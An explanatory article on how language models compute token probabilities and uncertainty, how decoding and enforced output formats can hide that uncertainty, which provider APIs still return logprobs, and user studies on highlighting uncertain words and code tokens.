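# How language models disclose, or hide, the uncertainty behind their text

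## What a model computes and what it shows

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which fragment of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do many coding assistants and translation tools. At each step, the model computes a probability for every fragment in its vocabulary, and the system around it prints one fragment. The reader sees a single fluent answer, without the alternatives the model rated as likely or their probabilities, unless somebody builds a way to show them.

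Developers of such a system have to decide whether to use this hidden material to show another answer, add a warning, or change the answer without telling anyone. A sensible decision depends on what the material is, and it is messier than a ranked list of alternative answers.

### From scores to words

The fragments are called tokens. A token is often a whole word and sometimes a piece of one, so that a model may build "Moscow" from "Mos" and a second piece. Given the text so far, the model assigns each token *i* a score *z*, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

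$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The operator of the system usually chooses *T*, the temperature. If a toy vocabulary has three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at *T* = 1 are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering *T* to 0.5 raises the first token's probability to 0.87, and raising *T* to 2 reduces it to 0.51, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Softmax sampling draws one at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and approaches greedy decoding as the temperature nears zero. Ari Holtzman and colleagues showed in 2020 that greedy decoding can produce repetitive or incoherent text, as *From Loops to Oops* (2024) recounts. To address this, they proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest group of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen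 total, such as 90%.

The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the tokens before it, so a chance choice early on can determine much of the answer. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, repeatedly sampled answers to the same prompts from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. For 27 of 61 prompts, the true and false answers diverged at the first token. Results from one small model are weak evidence about the large models people use, though all models that write this way share the mechanism.

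A system's committed text, or surface, is the words it has output and will treat as its answer. Its decoding state consists of the token probabilities, rival continuations and internal activations it holds while producing those words. The operator controls the serving conditions, which are which model answers, what hidden instructions it receives, which filters check its output and whether anything steers its behaviour. Token probabilities don't show the serving conditions. For example, a filter can delete a word even if the model gave it a probability of 0.99.

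### Entropy and calibration

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token holds all the probability. Two tokens at one half each give one bit, and four at a quarter each give two. Entropy doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so an even split between "Paris" and "Lyon" gives one bit, and so does an even split between "Paris" and "paris", which name the same city.

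Calibration compares confidence with results. A system is well calibrated at 70% confidence if about 70% of a large batch of answers given at that confidence are correct. The softmax does not guarantee this. A token's probability is an estimate of what text comes next, and in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023) doubt that it should obviously predict error, since it leaves out uncertainty about the model's design and its learned parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). A model can also have low entropy when it is wrong, as a three-billion-parameter model did when it misclassified the word "bug" in a software context in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026).

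### Why the probability spreads out

A model can be uncertain because it lacks a fact or because the question is ambiguous. *A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses* (Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of both cases on GPT-3.5, a now superseded OpenAI model. When the researchers asked for the cargo space of cars that do not exist, the probabilities of the five most likely tokens were low and roughly equal. When they asked about a real SUV without saying whether the rear seats were up or down, the probabilities often had two peaks. A question about the length of a well-documented vehicle produced one sharp peak. The researchers could distinguish these cases only by looking at the other likely tokens as well as the one the model printed.

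Wording is another cause. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) observed in *Surface Form Competition* that strings such as "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even when they mean the same thing, so a correct answer with many names can score lower than a wrong answer with only one. Software can reduce the problem by grouping answers by meaning before measuring their spread, but this takes extra computation.

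Other researchers use different categories. Baan and colleagues also include questions that have several good answers, such as whether people should keep guns at home. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) keeps that category but leaves out variation in wording, partly because such finer categories are hard to isolate in experiments. It considers a category useful if it calls for a different action from the others. Missing knowledge is a reason to consult outside sources, and an ambiguous question is a reason to ask the user what they meant. By that test, differences in wording deserve a category too, because they usually call for no action.

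The causes of uncertainty are harder to separate in a running system than to name. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) proposes to vary one thing at a time: paraphrase the question to estimate ambiguity, compare several versions of the model to estimate gaps in knowledge, and repeat the random draw to estimate the effect of decoding. But paraphrasing tests sensitivity to phrasing, and a question with two meanings may keep both in every paraphrase. One cause can also hide another. "What is the capital of Georgia?" has one answer for the American state and another for the country, but a model that has learned only about Atlanta will answer "Atlanta" on either reading, so the question will look clear. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) uses the term "epistemic leakage" for this kind of distortion, in which a lack of knowledge makes different readings produce the same response.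 A narrow distribution of answers is therefore weak evidence that the user asked a clear question.

### The cathedral

A question about a Russian church shows what competition between wordings can do to a single answer. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, present a case in which the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The reference data accept several names for it, and those names begin with different tokens. The paper gives the probabilities of the first token twice, in a figure and in its caption, and the two versions disagree:

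| First token | Figure | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| Saint | 0.244 | 0.244 |
| St | 0.131 | 0.115 |
| C | 0.115 | 0.131 |
| The | 0.009 | not listed |
| Stated total for the correct answer | 0.501 | 0.501 |
| Mos (wrong) | 0.312 | 0.312 |

Somebody seems to have swapped the values for "St" and "C". This does not affect the argument, since the three main openings add up to 0.490 either way. Adding "The" brings the sum to 0.499, just short of the stated total.

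Greedy decoding compares individual tokens, so it picks "Mos" at 0.312 over "Saint" at 0.244 and begins the wrong answer, even though the openings of the right answer together hold about half the probability. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition for multiple-choice questions that also applies to greedy decoding. Splitting an answer across several wordings can change the outcome only if the probability on the other wordings is at least as large as the gap between the top two candidates. Here the other wordings hold 0.255 and the gap is 0.068, so the condition is met.

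Sampling at temperature 1 would pick one of the right openings about half the time. Temperature 0.5 in effect squares each probability and rescales the results, which favours the most likely token. The squares of the four right openings sum to 0.090, while the square for the wrong opening, "Mos", is 0.097. The operator's choice of temperature therefore determines whether the right openings together are more likely than the wrong one. The figure of one half probably overstates the probability the model gave to the cathedral itself, because "The" can begin almost any answer.

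Yeom and colleagues then looked for the pattern in eighteen models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. Half were base models, which continue a text, and half had been through instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests. Each model answered 3,000 short factual questions by greedy decoding. A wrong answer counted as a commitment failure if the model gave the openings of the right answer a total probability of at least 0.2 when it committed to its answer. The larger models made fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of those mistakes were commitment failures. Among the tuned models, that share rose from 16% in the smallest to 41% (Qwen) and 47% (Llama) in the two largest.

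The paper attributes the effect to instruction tuning rather than size alone, but its numbers clearly support only a narrower claim, that tuning changes how much probability a model gives the wrong token when it fails. In failures at the first token, the average probability of the wrong token rises with size from 0.31 to 0.57 in the tuned Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the tuned Llama models, while it stays near 0.30 in most of the base models. The effect of tuning on how often models fail is less clear. The two largest base models have failure rates of 42% and 40%, close to those of their tuned counterparts. Both base models have the higher rate with a threshold of 0.1, and both tuned models do with a threshold of 0.4. The difference in probabilities fits a 2023 OpenAI finding, cited by Yeom and colleagues, that a model's probabilities were well calibrated after its initial training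 and much less so after further training on human feedback. A user who could see only the probability of the printed token would find the large tuned model's errors more convincing.

The cathedral example may also be atypical. About four fifths of the commitment failures begin with an acceptable token and go wrong afterwards, as when the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine". Yeom and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the probability on "Adam" in such a case may never have had anything to do with Smith. Failures at the first token, like the cathedral one, account for only 2.9% to 10.2% of the tuned models' wrong answers. In the large tuned models, the right answer's probability is usually concentrated on a single wording already, and a wrong token is still more probable. Adding up the probabilities of synonyms would therefore do little for the sort of model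 that most people talk to. Choosing the meaning with the highest total probability corrected 5.7% and 6.7% of first-token failures in the two largest base models, but only 2.4% and 1.8% in their tuned versions.

The paper's results for full-sentence answers contradict each other. The main text reports that when the model answers wrongly, it gives the right concept an average probability of 0.77 at the decisive step, but an appendix reports that the same model gives it essentially none. The results for short answers are more reliable.

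### Words fixed out of order

All of this assumes a model that writes from left to right. Diffusion language models start from a row of blanks, predict many of them at once and keep some of the predictions in each round. A rule that keeps the most confident predictions first can finalize the last line of a calculation before the lines above it exist. In an example from He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, the decoder finalized a total of $1,330 before the supporting sums were in place; the correct total was $1,430. Holding the answer back until everything else was complete raised accuracy from 57.0% to 62.3%, and making each number precede the results that depend on it raised accuracy to 72.0%. A reader of such an answer sees the working before the result and can't tell that the result came first. *Answer First, Reason Later*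 (2026) found that explicit instructions to reason made this reversal more common on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, when the decoder was free to choose its order. However, *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) reports that diffusion models tend to delay low-confidence tokens, such as final answers, while the reasoning settles, and the default settings of the two models that He and colleagues tested hold later text back to some degree. The order has to be measured for each system, and even then it may remain unclear because a model can finalize many tokens at once. DiffusionGemma, a public model that *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (2026) examined, finalizes about 13 to 26 at a time.

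### Alternatives, labels and silent alterations

A system that has more information than it shows can print an alternative, meaning another answer it could have given, beside the one it chose. For the capital of Georgia, it could print "Tbilisi" next to "Atlanta". An alternative is pointless when the two answers differ only in how they are written, as with "St Basil's" and "Saint Basil's". The system can instead attach a label, a notice that the answer is uncertain, incomplete, altered or written by another model. It can also make a silent alteration, such as dropping a doubtful sentence and presenting the rest as the whole answer. Serving conditions can also cause silent alterations, which may then have no connection with the model's uncertainty.

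The best way to disclose uncertainty depends largely on whether a person or a program receives the answer. A person who reads "probably" can decide to check, but downstream code, meaning software that takes the model's output as its input and acts on it, does only what its programmers provided for. *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a model that turns clinical questions into database queries. It scores ambiguity in the question separately from instability in the system, because ambiguity calls for a better question and instability calls for a review of the generated query. A query based on a misread question can still run and return plausible rows, and a written caution above the query is useless to a program that extracts the query and executes it. The program must receive the uncertainty as a value it can test. The most readily available such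 value has been the log-probability, or logprob, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to a token (about −1.16 for "Mos"). Some providers have since stopped supplying logprobs.

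## Token probabilities in programming interfaces

A program sends a prompt and some settings to a hosted model through an application programming interface (API), and the provider's server returns the model's text in a structured record. If the provider offers a logprobs field, the record can also include the probabilities behind the text. OpenAI's *Create a model response* documents one such API. Developers have to request the field, and the server then returns one entry for each token of the answer. Each entry contains the token, its bytes (the numeric codes of its characters), its logprob, and a list called top_logprobs with the same three items for the most likely tokens at that position. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported successfully requesting 20 alternatives per token from GPT-4.1 nano, a small model.

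A list of twenty tokens covers a tiny part of a model's vocabulary, which usually has between 50,000 and 150,000 tokens (Chen, Didisheim and Somoza, 2026, *Out of the Black Box*). The top few tokens tend to hold almost all the probability, so the list omits little when the answer is one word. The lists are less informative for longer answers because each one depends on the tokens already generated. It shows what else could have come next, but not how a different answer would have ended.

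### From a logprob to a decision

Suppose a company asks a model whether each of its contracts allows early termination, to be answered "yes", "no" or "unclear". For one contract, the model answers "yes" with a logprob of −0.105. The company's code reverses the logarithm to get a probability, $e^{-0.105} \approx 0.90$. If the probability meets a set threshold, the code files the answer. Otherwise it sends the contract to a lawyer.

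The right threshold depends on costs. If a review costs *R* and a wrong entry costs *E*, a review is worth its cost when $(1-p)E > R$, or equivalently when $p < 1 - R/E$. With reviews at $20 and errors at $500, the threshold is 0.96, so this contract goes to the lawyer. The formula assumes that the model is calibrated, which it may not be. A safer method is to run the model on old contracts with known answers, sort the results by probability, and find the point above which few enough are wrong. This works even if answers with a probability of 0.90 aren't right 90% of the time, provided that higher probabilities go with fewer errors.

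To get a label's probability, the code has to multiply the probabilities of the label's tokens if there are several, and add up the probabilities of different spellings, such as "yes" and "Yes". Chen and colleagues avoid both steps in their experiments by asking for a single letter.

A paragraph of text has no label to check. Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-FACETS*, summarise the model's confidence in a longer answer by the average logprob of its *n* tokens:

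$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

An average logprob can hide a single improbable token, even when that token matters most. If nine tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth, a date, has 0.30, the average corresponds to 0.88 per token, although the whole sequence has a probability of only 0.27. Lucas and colleagues also observe that raw logprobs are useful to engineers but hard for compliance officers to understand, so their tool displays the values visually, an approach related to colouring words by probability.

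### A test on financial news

Chen and colleagues tested whether token probabilities add useful information to the text a model produces. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 100,000 Reuters news items about individual companies and asked whether the return on the company's stock would be A (positive) or B (negative). The items dated from October 2023 to December 2024, after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised how the market reacted. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the stock moved in the predicted direction between that day's opening and close. This is a rough standard, because the items appeared between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., after some of the movement had already happened.

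For each item, they divided the probability of "A" by the combined probability of "A" and "B". They defined "inner confidence" as the distance of this ratio from one half, and used it to sort the items into five equal groups. Accuracy rose with every group, from about 51% in the lowest to 64.7% in the highest. Predictions from the bottom and top groups look the same in the text, since each is a single letter, but the probabilities show which ones are close to chance.

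The probabilities greatly overstated how often the model would be right. When the researchers repeated the task with six altered prompts, average inner confidence was between 0.476 and 0.485, which means that the model typically gave its chosen letter a probability of about 0.98. A developer who accepted only predictions with a probability of at least 0.95, expecting at most 5% errors, would have found more than a third of them wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore use only the ranking of the probabilities. There is some evidence that this ranking reflects how hard an item is to judge. Inner confidence fell slightly when the prompt mentioned disagreement among analysts about the news, but irrelevant words such as "doubt" and "hesitation" made no significant difference.

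A second experiment applied the ranking to simulated stock trading. GPT-4o judged news published overnight, and a simulated portfolio bought the stocks with mostly good news and bet against those with mostly bad news, holding both positions from the next market opening to the close. One version used every letter the model produced. Another ignored items whose inner confidence fell below a threshold, which the researchers reset each month to the value that had worked best over the previous three months. The prompt also asked the model to write a confidence score from 0 to 1 after its letter, so that the researchers could compare its inner confidence with the confidence it stated in text. The Sharpe ratio in the results is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by its volatility.

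| News items used | Annualised excess return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39.56% | 4.24 |
| High inner confidence | 49.62% | 5.15 |
| Low inner confidence | −9.80% | −0.39 |
| High stated confidence | 40.83% | 3.71 |
| Low stated confidence | −3.55% | −0.11 |

Dropping the least confident items, about 18% of the total, raised the Sharpe ratio by about a fifth, a statistically significant increase. Filtering by the stated score did not improve the ratio significantly. One defect is that the model writes the score after the letter, so the letter influences it. For the same news item, the score was on average 0.034 higher when the model happened to write "A" than when it wrote "B".

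The returns are a poor guide to future returns. The portfolio trades every day, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge would be expensive, and the sample covers only fifteen months. The strategy also did best where trading costs tend to be highest, with a Sharpe ratio of 5.02 among the smaller half of companies and 2.35 among the larger half. The comparison between filters is more convincing than the level of profit, because every version used the same news over the same period.

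### When the format leaves no room for doubt

Chen and colleagues deliberately left out a "neutral" answer because they wanted a direction for every item. Many business systems leave it out for a duller reason, such as a database column that accepts only true or false. Providers can enforce a format like this with constrained decoding. Before the system picks each token, it removes every token that would break the format and rescales the rest so that they sum to one. If *S* is the set of permitted answers, the new probability of an answer *y* is

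$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{\sum_{s \in S} p(s)}$$

Suppose that the company's database has room only for "yes" and "no", and that the model considers one contract unclear:

| Answer | Before the format applies | After it applies |
|---|---|---|
| unclear | 0.90 | not permitted |
| yes | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| no | 0.04 | 0.40 |

If the API reports the rescaled values, the code receives a valid "yes" with a probability of 0.60. A program that takes the likelier answer will record that the contract allows early termination, although the model gave that answer a probability of only 0.06. The model's most likely answer was "unclear", but the format imposed during serving silently changed it to "yes".

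A strict threshold would catch this case but not every case like it, because the rescaling preserves only the ratio between the permitted answers. If the model had given "yes" 0.099 and "no" 0.001, with "unclear" still at 0.90, the code would have received "yes" at 0.99. It would also have received 0.60 if the model had given "unclear" no probability and split the total 0.60 to 0.40 between "yes" and "no". A developer needs to know whether an API reports probabilities from before or after it removes the forbidden answers. One way to find out is to ask a question whose obvious answer the format forbids and look for that answer among the reported alternatives.

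Averaging the token probabilities hides the uncertainty in a structured answer even further. Structured answers usually come as JSON, a text format in which every value has a field name, and most of the brackets, quotation marks and names are compulsory. Once the tokens that would break the format are removed, the compulsory ones have probabilities near 1. An answer with seven of them and one "yes" at 0.60 has a geometric mean of about 0.94 per token. The code has to find the token that carries the decision and ignore the rest.

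The simplest remedy is to permit a third value, such as "unknown". The model then doesn't have to choose "yes" or "no" when neither fits, and the code can send the contract to a lawyer. Separate values for "not addressed in the contract" and "ambiguous wording" may be better, because the two cases call for different work. The model may not use the new value, so the developer should include some contracts with no clear answer in the tests. The rest of the software also has to handle the new value, because a later program that converts everything other than "yes" to "no" would discard the uncertainty.

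A refusal is different from doubt, and it needs its own field. Without one, a model that declines to analyse a contract may have to express this as "yes" or "no". In OpenAI's API, a message can contain either ordinary text or a separate refusal object with an explanation, and a program can check which it has received before reading the answer. Microsoft's guide to OpenAI's reasoning models on its Azure cloud service includes sample responses with a refusal field beside the text, empty when the model has complied. (Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has fields of its own for refusals and fallbacks.)

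The system can also report how much probability the format excluded, which is $m = 1 - \sum_{s \in S} p(s)$. In the contract example, *m* is 0.90, so the code can recover the original probability of "yes" as 0.60 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.06 and apply its threshold to that. If the API returns alternatives from before the removal, a developer can estimate *m* even if the provider doesn't report it. A high *m* doesn't always indicate doubt, because some of the excluded probability may belong to "Yes" with a capital letter, or to "The" as the first word of a sentence that would have said yes. A developer has to check a sample of the excluded tokens before treating *m* as a measure of uncertainty. In the finance study the problem was probably small, since Chen and colleagues found that "A" and "B" held most of GPT-4o's probability.

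### Which models still return logprobs

Chen and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that most private and open-source models supply these probabilities as a standard output. By late November that was no longer true of OpenAI's best models. OpenAI tells developers in *Using GPT-6* to remove the logprobs and top_logprobs parameters from any request unless its reasoning effort is "none". Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through a problem in hidden text before it answers. GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the guide, and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so they cannot return logprobs. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists five settings, the lowest of which is "low".

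GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none". The instruction to remove logprobs doesn't apply to them in that setting, which implies that the field works, though OpenAI doesn't explicitly say so. The guide doesn't cover gpt-6.2-astra, which already appears in OpenAI's code samples.

Developers' reports on OpenAI's forum suggest that they should test the logprobs field before relying on it. These are individual reports, and some may describe temporary faults. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had used logprobs to judge answers drawn from retrieved documents lost that check after moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. A reply traced the absence back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers found that several GPT-5 models returned the probability of the printed token with reasoning off, but the server failed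 when they asked for two or more alternatives. One of them later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but the same request to GPT-5.4 mini still failed. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) has no entry on logprobs between mid-January and 7 August, although the GPT-5.4 reports seem to date from that period.

Another post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, concerns the combination that the contract example needs, logprobs with an enforced output format. The poster wanted logprobs as a confidence signal for classification labels. GPT-5.1 returned nine entries for a plain answer but none when Structured Outputs, OpenAI's feature for enforcing a format, was on. GPT-4.1 returned logprobs even with the feature on. The GPT-5.1 request succeeded and returned an empty list, which is more dangerous than an error message because a careless check can miss it. In Python, a test of whether every item in a list exceeds a threshold returns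 "true" for an empty list, so the check would approve every answer once the logprobs stopped arriving. The code should treat missing logprobs as a reason for review.

The evidence on Google is weaker because it comes from the company's developer forum. In a 2026 thread, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether the lack of logprobs was a fault or a decision. An unnamed respondent answered that the system was working as intended and that Google no longer returns logprobs for "3.X models". In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, LossFunctionary got a similar reply about a newer Google interface that returned neither probabilities nor alternative answers. According to the reply, Google had simplified the interface by returning only the best answer instead of a list of candidates.

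Developers in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* reported that requests for log probabilities from Gemini 2.5, the previous generation, began to fail around 24 October 2025. The same requests had worked the day before, and the developers could find no announcement of a change. One of them got log probabilities back by using Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. J_Kvt later found that they worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

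| Models | Logprobs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Official guide (OpenAI) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Apparently, with reasoning off | Implied by the same guide |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | In part, with reasoning off | Developers' reports |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes, including with an enforced format | Developers' reports |
| Gemini 3.x | No | Forum reply to J_Kvt |
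| Gemini 2.5 | Yes, at least at times | Developers' reports |

The older models have the best reported support for token probabilities, but some are due to be retired. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027. GPT-4.1 was still in OpenAI's model list in August 2026.

### The case for withholding them

OpenAI gives no reason for the restriction in its guide, so any account of its motives is partly a guess. One likely motive is to make its models harder to copy. A company can imitate a competitor's model by training its own on that model's answers. If the answers come with 20 logprobs at each position, the imitator also learns how the original model rated 19 tokens that it didn't print.

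This is a good reason to limit the field, but a weaker reason to remove it. The contract program needs the probabilities of three labels at one position, which would help an imitator much less than 20 alternatives for every word of an essay. A provider could return rounded probabilities for a few labels that the developer names in advance, or limit the number of requests that include probabilities. Google seems to have once set such a limit, since a developer in *Get logprobs at output token level* quoted an error message about a daily maximum on requests with logprobs.

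The second argument is that the numbers mean little after hidden reasoning. By the time a reasoning model writes its answer, it has usually argued itself into a conclusion, and the probability of the answer depends on that argument. Suppose that the model's reasoning about a contract favours "yes" in 60% of runs and "no" in 40%, and that it then writes the favoured answer with a probability of 0.99. Every run will report 0.99, whichever way it went. The overall probability of "yes" is 0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.01, or about 0.60. Chen and colleagues give the general relation for a first piece of text $S_1$, a later piece $S_2$ and a prompt *P*:

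$$H(S_2 \mid P) = H(S_2 \mid S_1, P) + I(S_2; S_1 \mid P)$$

The left side is the total entropy of the later text. The first term on the right is the average entropy that remains after the earlier text is written, and the second is the average reduction due to the earlier text. In the contract example, the total is about 0.97 bits. Only 0.08 bits remain after the reasoning, and the final token's logprob can reflect only that remainder.

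This argument is sound but limited. It would justify a warning about how to read the field, and it is consistent with OpenAI's rule, which exempts requests with reasoning off. But it does not help someone who wants to use GPT-6 Astra for a simple classification and cannot turn the reasoning off.

Users who lose access to logprobs can ask the model to state its confidence, but stated confidence failed as a filter in the finance study. They can also send the same question many times and count the answers. With a reasoning model, the count captures disagreement that a single logprob misses, because the model reasons afresh in each run. However, twenty runs cost about twenty times as much as one, and an answer with a probability of 4% still has a 44% chance of never appearing. Estimating a probability of 6% to within two percentage points takes roughly 540 runs. By contrast, the provider's system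 already computes the token probabilities when it generates a single answer.

A company can instead run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own machines and read the full probability distribution. That distribution describes the open model's uncertainty and is a poor guide to when a different model is guessing, so the company benefits from it only if the open model also makes the decision.

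An open model that provides logprobs can be the better choice even when it is less accurate. Suppose a company has 1,000 contracts and enough lawyers to review 200. A model without logprobs makes 50 errors, and because the company can't tell where they are, it reviews 200 contracts at random, finds about 10 errors and leaves 40. A weaker model makes 100 errors, but 80 of them are among the 200 answers with the lowest confidence according to its logprobs, so reviewing those answers leaves only 20. If only 50 of the errors were in that group, the first model would be the better choice. The company therefore has to measure how well the logprobs identify errors on its own contracts before it chooses.

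## Highlighting uncertain words

Software can show ordinary readers a model's token probabilities by shading each word. OpenAI's playground, a web page for trying out its models, had an option for this by 2023. LLMbench (Berry, 2026) is a newer browser tool for scholars who want to read model output closely. It leaves tokens with a probability above about 70% unshaded and colours the rest from pale yellow through orange to deep red as the probability falls. Clicking on a token opens a list of alternatives.

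In Berry's example, two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, answer a question about an essay by the novelist Italo Calvino. About a quarter of the tokens in their answers, 174 in all, had a probability below 70%. The 26th token of Gemini's answer had a probability of only 12%. Berry wants the colours to show readers that the text could have come out differently, and they do. He doesn't claim that a quarter of it was wrong. Using the colours to find mistakes requires the further assumption that improbable words tend to be wrong.

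### From tokens to a shaded word

When a word consists of several tokens, the software needs a rule for combining their probabilities. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, average the logprobs of the word's *n* tokens, reverse the logarithm and subtract the result from one:

$$u = 1 - \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_k\right)$$

Suppose a model writes "uncertainty" as "un", "certain" and "ty", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The logprobs are −0.105, −0.693 and −0.223, and their average is −0.341. Reversing the logarithm gives 0.71, so the word's uncertainty is about 0.29, or 29%. In the display that Villavicencio and colleagues built, a darker red background means higher uncertainty. Readers can hover over a word to see its exact value and choose a threshold below which words stay plain. "Uncertainty" would be red with the threshold at 25%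 but plain at 50%.

Averaging stops long words from looking doubtful just because they have more tokens. Without it, the uncertainty in this example would be 1 − (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.64. But averaging can hide doubt within a word, just as it can within a whole answer. If the first token of a drug name has a probability of 0.30 and the three that complete it have 0.99 each, the formula gives an uncertainty of 0.27. A one-token word with a probability of 0.30 would get 0.70. Names and technical terms often take several tokens, so the rule can understate the doubt about the words a reader has most reason to check. Using the lowest token probability in each word would avoid this, but it would also put more red on the page.

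### Programmers and two kinds of highlight

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested whether highlights help people find errors in computer code. Code suits this test because automatic checks, called unit tests, can establish whether a program works. The code came from Codex, a now outdated OpenAI model, in June 2022. Thirty employees of a large American technology company each tried to correct three short Python programs in which Codex had made mistakes, with ten minutes for each. One program was meant to check whether a number's only prime factors are 2, 3 and 5, another to write a number in base 7, and the third to find the most common word in a paragraph.

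Every participant worked on one program without highlights, one with highlights on tokens of low generation probability, and one with highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to edit. To find the likely edits, the researchers asked nine other programmers to correct the code, six for each program, and highlighted the tokens that at least four of the six changed. They set the probability cut-off at 0.694 so that both rules would highlight the same amount of code. The two rules marked 205 and 203 characters across the three programs.

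| Average result | No highlights | Low generation probability | Likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per program | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Participants finished about a minute sooner with the edit-based highlights than with the probability-based ones, a significant difference. They were also faster with the edit-based highlights than with no highlights, but this difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.066), though they added significantly fewer characters. The probability-based highlights brought no significant benefit over plain code. With thirty participants, the differences in unit tests could easily be due to chance. The time limit probably reduced the differences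 in speed, because 44% of participants ran out of time with the edit-based highlights and 70% did in each of the other two conditions.

The rules highlighted very different things. In the base-7 program, the only error that the unit tests could detect was a superfluous "0". The edit rule highlighted only that zero, while the probability rule highlighted correct words such as "class", "if" and "return". In the prime-factor program, Codex closed its blocks with "end", which is not a Python keyword, but the probability rule did not highlight it. This is probably because Codex had already slipped into the style of another programming language, in which "end" would be expected there. An earlier mistake can therefore make a later one more likely, so that the probability rule misses it.

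Highlighting had little effect when it fell on sound code. Participants changed 26% of the tokens that the probability rule highlighted, and 23% of the same tokens when they were not highlighted. For the edit rule, the figures were 65% and 47%. Highlights apparently changed what people did only when they marked something a programmer could recognise as wrong.

The edit rule came from people who had already corrected the same three programs, an advantage that no product would have. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that companies could train a general version on records of how programmers edit code written by assistants. Even that version would miss any error that programmers habitually overlook. Highlights also can't mark missing code. Deleting the zero from the base-7 program satisfied the unit tests but left out a special case, and some participants in every condition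 submitted it that way.

In interviews, some participants were puzzled that a system would mark its own mistakes. One called it "kind of weird", and another thought the tool should not show code it had identified as incorrect. The probability rule highlights places where the model had other options, but the colour doesn't distinguish these from known errors. Someone who takes a highlight to mean "this is an error" could reasonably expect the tool to correct the code instead. Hiding the doubtful code, however, would prevent the programmer from repairing it.

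### Doubt about words, steps or whole answers

Prose is harder to check than code, and its readers are often not experts. Villavicencio and colleagues tested such readers in a larger experiment, which they presented in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They looked for people with a degree and some experience of language models, and excluded anyone who worked in medicine. They recruited 275 Americans online, excluded 83 who failed screening or attention checks, and assigned the remaining 192 to four equal groups.

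Each participant answered eight medical questions with "yes" or "no" after reading an answer by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Four of the answers were wrong. For example, the model wrongly answered that Benadryl, an antihistamine, does not contain more antihistamine than Rhinocort, a steroid nasal spray. All groups read the same text and could follow links to sources or search the web. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The second saw a single percentage for the whole answer, and the third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a percentage. The fourth saw the words shaded red according to the formula above.

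| Estimated average | None | Whole answer | Reasoning step | Word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0%* |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.58 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 3.62 |

An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group that saw no uncertainty.

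The word-level display made people agree with the AI more often, although it was meant to make them more careful. The reported odds of agreeing were 1.62 times as high as without any display. The percentages in the table imply an odds ratio of about 1.3, and the difference may arise because the researchers' model adjusts for variation between people and between questions. The result is barely statistically significant, and the researchers tested many outcomes, so it needs replication.

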